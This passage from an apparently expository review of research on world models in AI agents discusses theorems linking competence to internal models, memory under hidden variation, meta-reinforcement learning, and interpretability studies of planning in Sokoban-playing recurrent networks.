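Long goals give a further reason to doubt that any agent will be competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic policy is suboptimal and uses only the current state and the goal, then for every δ below 1, some goal is long enough that the policy falls short of the standard δ sets. For example, if an agent is 99 per cent as reliable as the best policy on each leg of a journey, and these ratios multiply, then it is less than 1 per cent as reliable over 500 legs.

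This result doesn't refute the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. The result also covers a narrower class of agents, because Richens and colleagues let the agent use its history, and an agent with an ordered list of sub-goals will generally need some record of which comes next. But it suggests that a single δ for all goals is the wrong thing to measure in a large environment. One corner of the maze where the agent always failed would raise δ to 1, even if the agent never had to go there.

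Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone, and ask the agent to choose between exactly r openings and exactly r + 1. With ten pushes and a probability of 0.7, the best agent prefers the larger number until r reaches 7. Their estimate is then (r + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.68. For a transition that passes the test, the error is at most

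1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below ½. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.037, half the limit from the original formula. At n = 10,000 the order reverses, with 0.031 against 0.0075, because the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. The new bound is an improvement for agents that are very reliable over moderate distances, which is also how Lu and colleagues describe it.

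To decide whether a transition passes, the examiner must already know its true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. The procedure can therefore audit an agent in a known environment, but it can't discover facts about an unknown one. Lu and colleagues also prove that something like this outside check is hard to avoid. When an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would be good. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent could then recover a model of the false environment instead of the real one.

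In their experiments, the error on certified transitions fell as the goals got longer, while the error on the rest stayed high. They also built a maze with 625 states and placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. As in the earlier experiment, the agents planned with an explicit model estimated from random walks. Their plans could only be as good as those estimates, so the contrast is roughly what one would expect from a working certificate.

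In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that uses only actions suited to its intended effects. They prove that good performance on long tasks built from those actions implies an accurate model of those actions, but not necessarily of others. They also argue that a partial model can make planning much faster, because the planner has fewer possibilities to search. Nayebi lists another recent extension, by Harwood and colleagues, among the results that recover a model when the agent can observe its whole environment.

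These results make the claim more believable but narrower. An agent that is good at a certain range of long tasks must have information about the parts of the environment that those tasks test. It may have none about the rest, so saying that it "has a world model" hides how uneven the model could be.

### When the environment changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier studied agents that face changes to the environment rather than to their goals. They proved that an agent whose regret stays within a fixed limit across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents which parts of the environment affect which others. Using synthetic data, they also recovered the causal structure from how an agent's policy responded to the changes.

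The direction of causation matters when the environment changes, but not when only the goals vary. Suppose a light above the maze's door is on whenever the bolt is open. If someone removes the bulb, an agent that wrongly believes the light causes the bolt to open will stop trying the door, even though it still opens.

The conclusion holds "even under mediation", where an action influences the outcome through other parts of the environment, according to the title of a follow-up by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which cites this follow-up, gives the planner a causal model from the start and shows how to plan when the planner doesn't know which change has occurred. It therefore shows how a causal model can be used, whereas the 2024 theorem shows that some agents need one.

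Varying the goals yields some causal knowledge. Nayebi points out that if choosing an action amounts to intervening on the environment, the recovered probabilities predict the effects of interventions. They generally don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose pushing and kicking each open a door half the time. The latch might stick half the time, so that whenever a push fails, a kick would have failed too. Or kicks might succeed exactly when pushes fail. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so no goal about what the door will do can distinguish them, and even a perfect agent doesn't need to know which is true.

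### Ordinary tasks and diagnostic ones

An engineer is unlikely to train a robot on a goal such as turning left and then having a door open at most six times in ten. So whether the theorem applies to real agents depends on whether ordinary tasks test the same knowledge in another form.

Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses far fewer goals than their theorem covers, about one bet for each combination of threshold and transition. For their 20-state environment with 50 attempts per bet, that is still around 100,000 bets. They think many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, but leave identifying them to future work. They also propose trying the extraction on existing agents that follow instructions written in the same formal language of ordered goals. That would be a better test than either published experiment, because the experimenters would not have to put a model in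 the agent first.

The maintenance robot example suggests that an everyday task might reveal only part of what an agent knows about its environment. If the repair takes three steps and each works 90 per cent of the time, the whole repair works about 73 per cent of the time. An observer could find upper and lower bounds for that figure by varying the robot's chance of finding an engineer, but wouldn't learn how much each step contributes to it. And if an engineer is always available, the robot can do well without any information about the machine.

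The diagnostic bets also rule out the strategy that Brooks recommended. The agent has to bet on its first move, before it has touched the door. If it could push the door a hundred times and count the openings before betting, it would do well with no advance knowledge of that door. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this matters when they describe an animal that must solve such tasks without repeated attempts because failure could kill it. Many tasks do allow repeated attempts, and training on them could teach the agent to explore well rather than teach it facts about one environment. The agent would then build its model as it explored and keep it in memory, so testing the agent before it had explored wouldn't reveal a model.

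Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The first claim follows from the theorem if "model-free" describes the finished agent and "general" is used in their sense. The second is more doubtful, because even if every sufficiently general agent contains a model, training on reward alone might be the most efficient way to produce such an agent. The theorem is about what a competent agent has learned, so it gives no reason to prefer one training method over another.

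### Information without planning

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not plan with the model its policy encodes. Suppose an agent handles the 100,000 diagnostic bets with a lookup table listing "left" or "right" for each bet, then wanders until it has made its attempts. If the entries are correct, the extraction procedure will recover an accurate model from this agent, because the point where the entries change from "right" to "left" gives the door's probability. Yet the table is just a set of special-case rules, and no part of the agent predicts anything.

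The pressure to generalise would probably push a trained network away from such a table. A single stored number for the door, with a rule for comparing it to the threshold, replaces 50 entries and also covers thresholds that never came up in training. An agent that worked this way would have something much closer to an explicit model. It still wouldn't need to plan, because after the opening bet it can move at random, as Cifuentes describes.

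It is also unclear where in a network the model would have to be. Richens and colleagues argue that the activity of any sufficiently capable network must encode the model, since the policy depends on that activity. This is true of the activity across all the bets, but on a single bet the network needs to compute only enough to choose a side. An experimenter who looked at its activity during one episode might therefore find no probability for the door.

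The case for rich internal structure is stronger if the agent is competent at every goal up to some considerable depth. Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with the depth, so no physical table could hold an answer for each, and the agent would have to work out its answers from something more compact. Planning with a model is the obvious way, but nobody has proved that it is the only one.

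## Does hidden variation between tasks require memory and inference?

Most of the theorems about world models assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment. When it can't, it may need memory, as in Irpan and Song's example of hidden gravity. Suppose the door in the two-room maze opens with a push on some days and a pull on others, but always looks the same. The agent gets one try. If it pushes with probability p, it succeeds with probability p on push days and 1 − p on pull days. When the two kinds of day are equally common, it succeeds half the time whatever p is. To do better, it has to push more often on push days than on pull days, and because the door looks the same on both, it can only do that by using information it kept from earlier.

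Memory can help only if something earlier distinguished the days, such as a notice in the first room. The agent needs memory only if no single action works on both. If a kick always opened the door, the agent could kick it every time and ignore the notice. Two papers from 2026 quantify this argument, one for agents that do well on average and the other for agents that do well in every hidden condition.

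### What it costs to forget

Nayebi again has the agent place bets. Each bet is on a test, which consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of outcomes, such as pushing the door and seeing it open. The agent uses its memory to bet for or against the outcome before the actions take place.

His Theorem 5 is about pairs of histories that end in the same observation. After one history the outcome has a probability of at least ½ + γ, and after the other it has a probability of at most ½ − γ. If both histories leave the agent with the same memory, it has to bet the same way after each. Its regret then has a lower limit:

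average regret ≥ q × c/2, where c is again 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

Here q is how often the evaluation presents such a pair and test to an agent whose memory is the same after both histories. Such an agent's chances of being wrong after the two histories add up to 1, even if it bets at random. It loses at least c when it is wrong on a bet this clear, so its average loss over the two histories is at least c/2.

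If the door opens with 90 per cent probability after one history and 10 per cent after the other, γ is 0.4 and c is about 0.89. An agent that confuses such histories in a tenth of the evaluation has an average regret of at least 0.044. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can confuse them in at most about 2 per cent of the evaluation.

An agent could make these bets perfectly by remembering only which outcome is more likely, without knowing any probabilities. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which a hidden event has, for example, a 60 per cent chance in one and a 90 per cent chance in the other, yet the best bet on every test is the same in both. If the agent must also compare each outcome with lotteries of known odds, its choices reveal a probability. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2δ̄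 + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the typical error is up to 0.15. So whether an agent needs graded beliefs or only a record of the more likely outcome depends on the tasks, as in Wentworth's repaired theorem.

Nayebi also derives a corollary about "regimes", hidden conditions that persist and change which actions are good, such as push days and pull days. On a test where a change of regime reverses a clear bet, an agent with low regret has the same memory in both regimes with probability at most 2δ̄/c. He takes this to mean that varied tasks create pressure for persistent internal variables that track the regime. He compares these variables to the emotions that influence an animal's behaviour across many activities. He presents this as a claim about how an agent is organised, with no implication that it feels anything.

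The corollary supports a weaker conclusion than that comparison suggests. It requires the agent's memory to differ whenever the regime reverses a clear bet, but that difference could take a different form after each history. An agent that stored everything it had seen would satisfy the corollary without having any single variable for the regime. Nayebi does prove that the memories of two agents with vanishing regret must match, up to relabelling, if both agents store only the distinctions that the clear bets require. Wentworth's repaired theorem depends on a similar assumption.

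### How different the memories must be

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, make a stronger assumption and get a more specific result. In their setting, each episode takes place in one of several hidden domains with different dynamics. The agent knows its goal but not the domain. For two domains A and B, there is a state that every good policy is likely to reach, where every action that is good in A is bad in B.

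Suppose the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most ε in each domain. It reaches the shared state at step t with a probability of at least ρ, and a wrong action there costs at least g. With a discount factor of γ, the agent's chance of choosing wrongly at that state can be no more than

η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

The agent therefore takes an action suited to A with a probability of at least 1 − η in domain A and at most η in domain B, where each domain has its own η. The state and the goal are the same, so only a difference in memory can explain the difference in behaviour. Theorem 1 measures this difference in memory by the total variation distance between the distributions of memory states in the two domains, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The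 theorem shows that it is at least 1 minus the sum of the two η values.

For example, if the agent always reaches the door at step 3, the discount factor is 0.99, a mistake loses the agent 0.5 and its shortfall is about 0.05, then η is about 0.1 in each domain. The distributions must therefore differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the domains were equally common, an observer who read the memory perfectly could name the domain at least 90 per cent of the time.

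In the usual theory of partially observable environments, an agent can act optimally by tracking the probability of each hidden state. Yamin and colleagues show that a good agent has to keep some of that information, whether or not it calculates probabilities. But they compare the agent with one that knows its domain from the start and acts optimally in it, so any time the agent takes to find out its domain counts against it.

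### A fork with swapped controls

The researchers illustrated the theorem with a small grid called ForkWorld. A four-cell corridor leads to a fork, where one three-cell arm goes up and another goes down. The agent knows its position and which end it has to reach. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are secretly swapped. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end within 50 steps and loses 0.01 for every step.

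The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight training runs (seeds) per kind. They told two of these agents whether the controls were swapped. For each of the others, they trained a linear probe to read the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position from its activity and chosen action, and compared the decoder's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the most common next position.

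| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits | Decoder error at fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Window of last three observations, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
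| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe's accuracy was 0.48 for all four agents that weren't told the domain, which is no better than chance. The corridor contains no clue about the vertical controls, so the agents had nothing to remember. An agent that presses "up" and moves down can tell which domain it is in, and when the agents with memory returned to the fork, the probe identified the domain almost perfectly.

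A memoryless agent that always does the same thing in the same place can succeed in at most 50% of episodes, but the trained one succeeded in only 19%. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals at the fork, which left the agent hesitating there or retreating along the corridor. The theorem explains why an agent without memory can't do well in both domains, but the further drop to 19% is a failure of training.

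Training failures also complicate the comparison between kinds of memory. The recurrent agent that was told the domain succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, although it did not need to remember anything. That the other recurrent agents sometimes failed is therefore poor evidence that they had trouble inferring the domain. The simple window did at least as well as the recurrent networks, but the margin is small. Neither the controls nor the agents' choices were random in the final evaluation, so each trained agent either always succeeded or always failed in each of the four combinations of goal and domain. Over eight seeds, a success rate of 0.88 corresponds to 28 successes out of 32, and 0.78 to 25.

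The window's success also shows that this kind of hidden variation can require little memory. A single step into an arm reveals the domain, and that evidence is still within the last three observations when the agent returns to the fork. The designers gave the network those observations, so it only had to learn to use them. If the delay between the clue and the decision were longer, the window would no longer contain the clue.

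Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to any agent in ForkWorld that has to discover the domain for itself. The best route passes through the fork once, and on that first visit every such agent's memory is the same in both domains. By the theorem, then, none of them can be near enough to optimal to meet its conditions. The differences in memory appeared only on later visits, which an agent makes when its first choice turns out badly. The experiment clearly illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test the numerical bound.

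The decoder results relate to a second theorem, which links memory to knowledge of the environment's dynamics. If the memory is enough to predict the values of a suitable set of test goals, then some decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it. The premise already assumes most of this conclusion, because the value of each test goal is essentially a prediction about the next state.

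In ForkWorld, the decoders for the recurrent agents made 63 per cent fewer errors than the baseline without past actions and 41 per cent fewer with them. These figures are hard to compare because they combine first visits with later ones. An agent that guesses on its first visit and returns only when it was wrong makes two uninformed visits for every informed one. Even a perfect decoder would be wrong about a third of the time for such an agent, which matches the error rate for the window agent. The recurrent agents' lower error rates might only mean that they returned to the fork more often.

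### Learning without changing the parameters

An agent in ForkWorld tries something, sees the result and changes its behavior while its parameters stay fixed. Over many attempts, this amounts to the kind of learning Matt Botvinick described.

In *RL²*, one of the early demonstrations, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on a series of randomly chosen environments. Each environment lasted for several episodes, which together made up a trial. At every step, the network received its observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal for whether the episode had ended. Its internal activity carried over between episodes in the same environment but was reset for the next environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the network's parameters to increase the total reward over the trial.

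That last choice matters because a network that maximised the reward from each episode separately would gain nothing by spending the first one exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that when the total reward across episodes counts, the network benefits from exploring quickly and using what it finds in later episodes. The design does not specify how it should explore.

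Duan and colleagues tested the method on "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown chances of success. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, their network averaged 83.5 successes. An approximation to the Gittins index, a method that is optimal when the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less, averaged 82.8, and random choice averaged 49.9. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 successes, fewer than the Gittins approximation's 463.7.

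To find out why, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, and it then performed just as well. The network was therefore capable of a better strategy that training on reward had failed to find. This demonstrates more directly the problem that the results from ForkWorld's recurrent agents suggest.

The results were similar for randomly generated environments with 10 states and 5 actions. The network earned more than the best standard method over 10 episodes (156.2 versus 150.2) but less over 100 episodes (1,913.7 versus 1,973.9). The researchers suggest that the network did well in short trials because it learned to stop exploring sooner when there wasn't enough time to map the environment.

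Wang, Botvinick and colleagues described the same approach in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). Later work, including a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues, used the slow and fast kinds of learning to model different parts of the brain, often with the prefrontal cortex in a central role. Fang and Rajan note in *From Memories to Maps* (2025) that Wang and colleagues had interpreted their 2016 agents' behaviour as a form of planning with a model. Wang and colleagues based that interpretation on what the agents did, not on their internal workings.

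### Does the network track probabilities?

For simple bandit problems, mathematicians know exactly what the best agent would do. This agent, called Bayes-optimal, starts with the true distribution of tasks, updates the probability of each possibility as evidence comes in, and uses those probabilities to choose its actions. With two levers, it needs to remember only how many times each has paid out and failed to pay out, not the order of the results.

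In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. The two behaved almost identically. Networks that started from different random parameters also converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the trained and optimal agents by treating each agent as a machine that moves from state to state as it receives observations. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's so that the same inputs lead both to matching states and the same outputs. The researchers trained small networks to translate states in both directions. The translated states were close to the real ones in almost all cases, and they concluded that the two kinds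 of agent had a similar computational structure.

However, untrained networks often scored about as well as trained ones on the match between states. A recurrent network with random parameters still mixes each new input into its activity, and a flexible translator may recover the counts from that mixture. Powerful probes raise the same difficulty. A match between states can therefore show that the evidence is still in the network without showing that the network has organised it into a belief.

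*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to tasks where hidden states change over time or the agent must give up reward to get information. In one task, the agent chooses between two doors. It gains a reward of 10 if it opens the door hiding a treasure and loses 100 if it opens the door hiding a tiger. It can give up 1 to listen for the tiger, but sometimes hears it behind the wrong door.

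If each report is right 70 per cent of the time, two matching reports have a probability of about 0.84 of being right. Opening the other door is worth the risk only above 0.91, so the agent needs a third matching report. If the tiger doesn't move, an optimal agent needs to remember only the difference between the number of reports for each door. An agent that also remembered their order would do just as well, but its memory would contain more than the optimal belief.

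The networks trained in the style of RL² seem to have had this kind of surplus. They got nearly optimal rewards on most of the tasks, but optimal beliefs translated poorly into the activity of their recurrent layers, as one would expect if several internal states corresponded to a single belief. So reward led the networks to keep the information they needed but not to discard the rest.

Kuo and colleagues then trained a second kind of agent to predict its next observation and reward. They trained its memory only on these predictions, and used reward to train a separate policy that used the memory. The memory reached the policy through a compact layer, which matched the optimal beliefs more closely than the RL² agents' layer did in every task. The two layers were the same size, so compression alone doesn't explain the improvement. Using reward to train the memory as well didn't improve the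 match.

On the harder tasks, the difference affected performance too. In one bandit problem, one of ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh lever gives a smaller reward whose size identifies the best lever, so 0.3, for example, means the third. The RL² agents learned to pull the eleventh lever first but didn't use this information consistently, whereas the agents trained to predict learned the best strategy. The RL² agents also fell short on the hardest version of the tiger task, in which the tiger moves and the reports are unreliable.

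The prediction-trained agents also performed better when conditions changed. After training on moving tigers with reports that were right 70 per cent of the time, they averaged −15.9 when the accuracy rose to 80 per cent, compared with −25.6 for RL². The researchers attribute this to better representations, which is plausible, but the agents differed in their whole training method, not just in how compact their memories were.

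The improved agents weren't model-free, so the results are evidence that hidden variation and reward aren't enough to produce a neat internal belief, even in tasks where one would be useful.

### Algorithms inside transformers

Recent work on in-context reinforcement learning, which is learning without parameter updates, often uses transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate record of each past step and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the relevant ones. Because the records are separate, an experimenter can block access to one and see whether the agent's decision changes.

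Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer on two families of mazes, 5 by 5 grids and branching trees. In each new maze, the network received a record of another agent's exploration and had to choose an action from a given position. It learned from examples of the best action, not from reward. In grids with unfamiliar landmarks, it usually needed to see the goal only once. Even when the record contained just a roundabout path, the network took a shortcut in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

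They then looked for two familiar algorithms. One estimates each position's value and moves towards higher values. In the tree mazes, a probe could recover those values reliably only within two or three steps of the goal, which isn't enough to guide an agent through the whole maze. The other plans a path by following known transitions from the current position to the goal. But the network still chose correctly when, at the moment of decision, the researchers blocked its access to the records of places in between.

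In the grid, the network seems to have used geometry instead. It apparently built a map from the exploration record, worked out the direction of the goal and went that way. By the second layer, probes could read the agent's coordinates and the angle to the goal, and blocking records near the agent or the goal in that layer made the network's choices worse. This strategy works well on an open grid but would lead an agent into a wall that stood between it and the goal.

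The network used a different method in the tree mazes. Only six of the test maze's 127 positions require a turn down a particular branch, and the network strongly tended to go back towards the root everywhere else. While it processed the exploration record, it appeared to work backwards from the goal and mark the steps on the path from the root. To choose an action, it then looked for a marked record of its current position. When the researchers let the final decision draw only on records of that position, its choices were unaffected, but they got worse if those records were off the marked path.

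Fang and Rajan conclude that neither method fits the usual categories of model-free learning or planning with a model. For the tree mazes, that conclusion depends on whether planning has to happen at the moment of decision. The blocking experiments rule out a search along the path at that moment, but the network had already linked the steps together and stored the result. In both families, the hidden layout led the network to develop memory and inference, though the kind of inference was closely fitted to the mazes it trained on.

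Transformers can also implement textbook algorithms. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, give explicit parameters that make a simplified transformer block carry out SARSA, which updates the estimated value of an action using the reward and the estimated value of the next action. They do the same for actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and value estimates together.

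They also prove that training can find such parameters if the network imitates a teacher that already performs the desired updates, starts close enough to a solution, and trains on sufficiently varied environments. In experiments on small random environments, the trained networks had the predicted parameter structure and performed well in environments they hadn't seen. This makes it more credible that a network can learn a general learning algorithm and not just tricks for familiar mazes. However, the teacher supplied the algorithm here, whereas an agent trained on reward would have to discover it.

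## Do trained agents plan, or apply local rules?

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a model of its environment, but such an agent might still choose its actions by rules of thumb. Researchers have to examine an agent's network to find out whether it plans. Much of the best evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target loses the level.

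### An agent that behaves as if it plans

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on an 8 by 8 floor. Even without inner walls, the player and boxes can be arranged on that floor in about 38 million ways. A network can't memorise a move for every situation, but it might still learn good rules of thumb.

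Their best network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a recurrent memory with the same shape as the board. Each of its three layers keeps a short list of numbers for every square, and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs three rounds of updates, or "ticks", before each move. No part of the design simulates moves or compares routes.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of levels it hadn't seen. An agent built to simulate future moves solved 84 per cent, and one modelled on a standard planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. The DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5 per cent when it was trained on four boxes and tested on seven. Making it wait for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels helped it solve about 5 per cent more of them. A fixed rule that maps the current board to a move would not benefit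 from the wait, because the board stays the same.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour, and the DRC plans by that definition. But a network that only applies rules of thumb could also benefit from extra time, if those rules take several ticks to settle.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting. They trained a DRC for 250 million steps and looked for all three parts of this definition.

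The researchers guessed that the network would build its plans from facts about single squares, and they tested for two such facts. "Approach direction" is the side from which the agent will next step onto a square. "Push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. If a box stands two squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there, the push direction is "right" for the box's square and the one after it, and "never" for the target. Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the rest of the episode.

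Each of the main probes had only 160 weights, which it used to choose among five possible answers for a square from the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the raw board. That baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because one square of the raw board contains almost no information about where a box will go. But the result still shows that the network had computed something about the future and stored it at the square concerned. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly improved them.

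Bush and colleagues then drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board and watched them change. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that wouldn't work, then switched to a longer one. In another, a box's route switched to a different target.

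The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they also ran a broader test. In 1,000 episodes, they held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks on an unchanging board. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over those ticks. If the network had stored a fixed reaction to the board, the predictions should have been about as good at the start as at the end.

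### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent used these arrows, Bush and colleagues overwrote them. Each probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible answer. Adding that list to the network's activity g at a square,

g′ = g + w

makes the probe more likely to read that answer there. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. In half of the levels the choice was about where the agent walked, and in the other half it was about where it pushed a box. As a control, they added random lists of about the same size.

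| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After the change, the agent usually completed the level by the route the researchers had chosen, and in the examples they show, the decoded plan switched to that route too.

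Bush and colleagues also linked the arrows to the benefit of extra thinking time. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose future moves were easier to decode gained more from five steps of waiting. Ease of decoding and the gain from waiting could both simply increase with training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the overwriting.

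Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of the test on standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then changed the activity at a single square just enough to raise the probe's score for a new direction to a set value. The box went in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if a case counted as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked.

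The intervention seemed to work only when the new direction wouldn't obviously trap the box. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Neither of these should happen if the stored arrows were simply commands to the agent. The researchers also offer a less favorable explanation. They had changed one square while the others still held the old plan, and the contradiction may have made the network malfunction.

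Directions for the agent's own walk had much less effect in these levels, at 7.1 per cent on average, although they had worked very well for Bush and colleagues. A later analysis by some of the same researchers suggests this is because the agent's planned walk matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues had built levels to test that situation.

The 2024 study also found evidence that waiting helps by giving the agent time to improve its plan. The trained agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the decoded plan with F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. It averaged 51 per cent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other episodes,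 and then rose 60 per cent faster per step. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. In a new round of training that let agents stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, they replaced many of their circling steps with waiting.

The agent learned to give itself more time. In levels that it solved only after waiting six steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

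### How local rules make a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the 2024 network's weights. The three layers hold 96 numbers, called channels, for each square. The researchers found that 59 of these channels record planned paths. One, for example, has high values on squares from which a box will later move down. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 path channels chosen at random.

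Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target is in column 6 of the same row. The network first activates the "push right" channel near the box and near the target. One set of weights then copies the activity to the next square on the right, so a path grows forward from the box. A mirror-image set copies it to the left, so another path grows backward from the target. The two paths meet after a few ticks. Connections between channels for different directions let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

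If a wall blocks the path at column 4, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights that extend paths then carry the negative value back along the row, which erases the path square by square and leaves room for a detour. Two directions competing at the same square suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and saw both appear before one took over. When they removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

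The network even handles two boxes that must cross the same square at different times, by storing the later move in separate long-term channels until the earlier one is over.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network didn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. In the 2025 analysis, the network does form competing plans and choose between them, though more crudely than a textbook planner would. The activity along a path doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. Short routes usually win because they connect the box to the target sooner. The network therefore eliminates impossible routes and tends to keep shorter ones, but it doesn't seem to calculate each route's value.

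On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found the kind of agent Hubinger and colleagues predicted, one that pursues a goal through internal search. They also describe the weights as part of a learned model of the environment, because the weights encode where a push moves a box and which moves a wall blocks. They found the same kinds of weights in networks from four other training runs.

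The mechanism suggests that an agent can plan by applying local rules. Each step relates a square to its neighbours, much as in the labelling procedure that solves any grid maze. Unlike one of Brooks's robots, the DRC applies its rules to an internal representation of the future before it moves. Because the rules are the same on every square, the network can combine them into routes for boards it has never seen.

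They also have limits. The 2024 network, with its output stage replaced by a simpler one, solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. It solved long zigzag corridors up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it waited. The 2025 analysis gives a way to extend such a limit that would have been hard to guess without understanding the mechanism. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network sustain longer paths, and it solved a 40 by 40 level.

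### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it can plan without remembering where it has been. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train blind agents to reach points such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west" in digital copies of real houses. The agents knew their position and heading relative to where they started, but they couldn't feel the walls. Their recurrent memory had no built-in grid or other spatial layout.

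In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time, with a path-efficiency score of 62.9 per cent. The researchers compared them with a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. When told whether to go left or right at each wall, the program always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46 per cent. Local rules are therefore enough to reach the goal here if those hints are provided. The agents also relied on wall-following, but their higher efficiency still needs explaining.

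Memory is part of the explanation. An agent restricted to its latest observation almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving as the agent could use more of its history, up to about the last 1,000 steps. The agent therefore uses information it stored long before.

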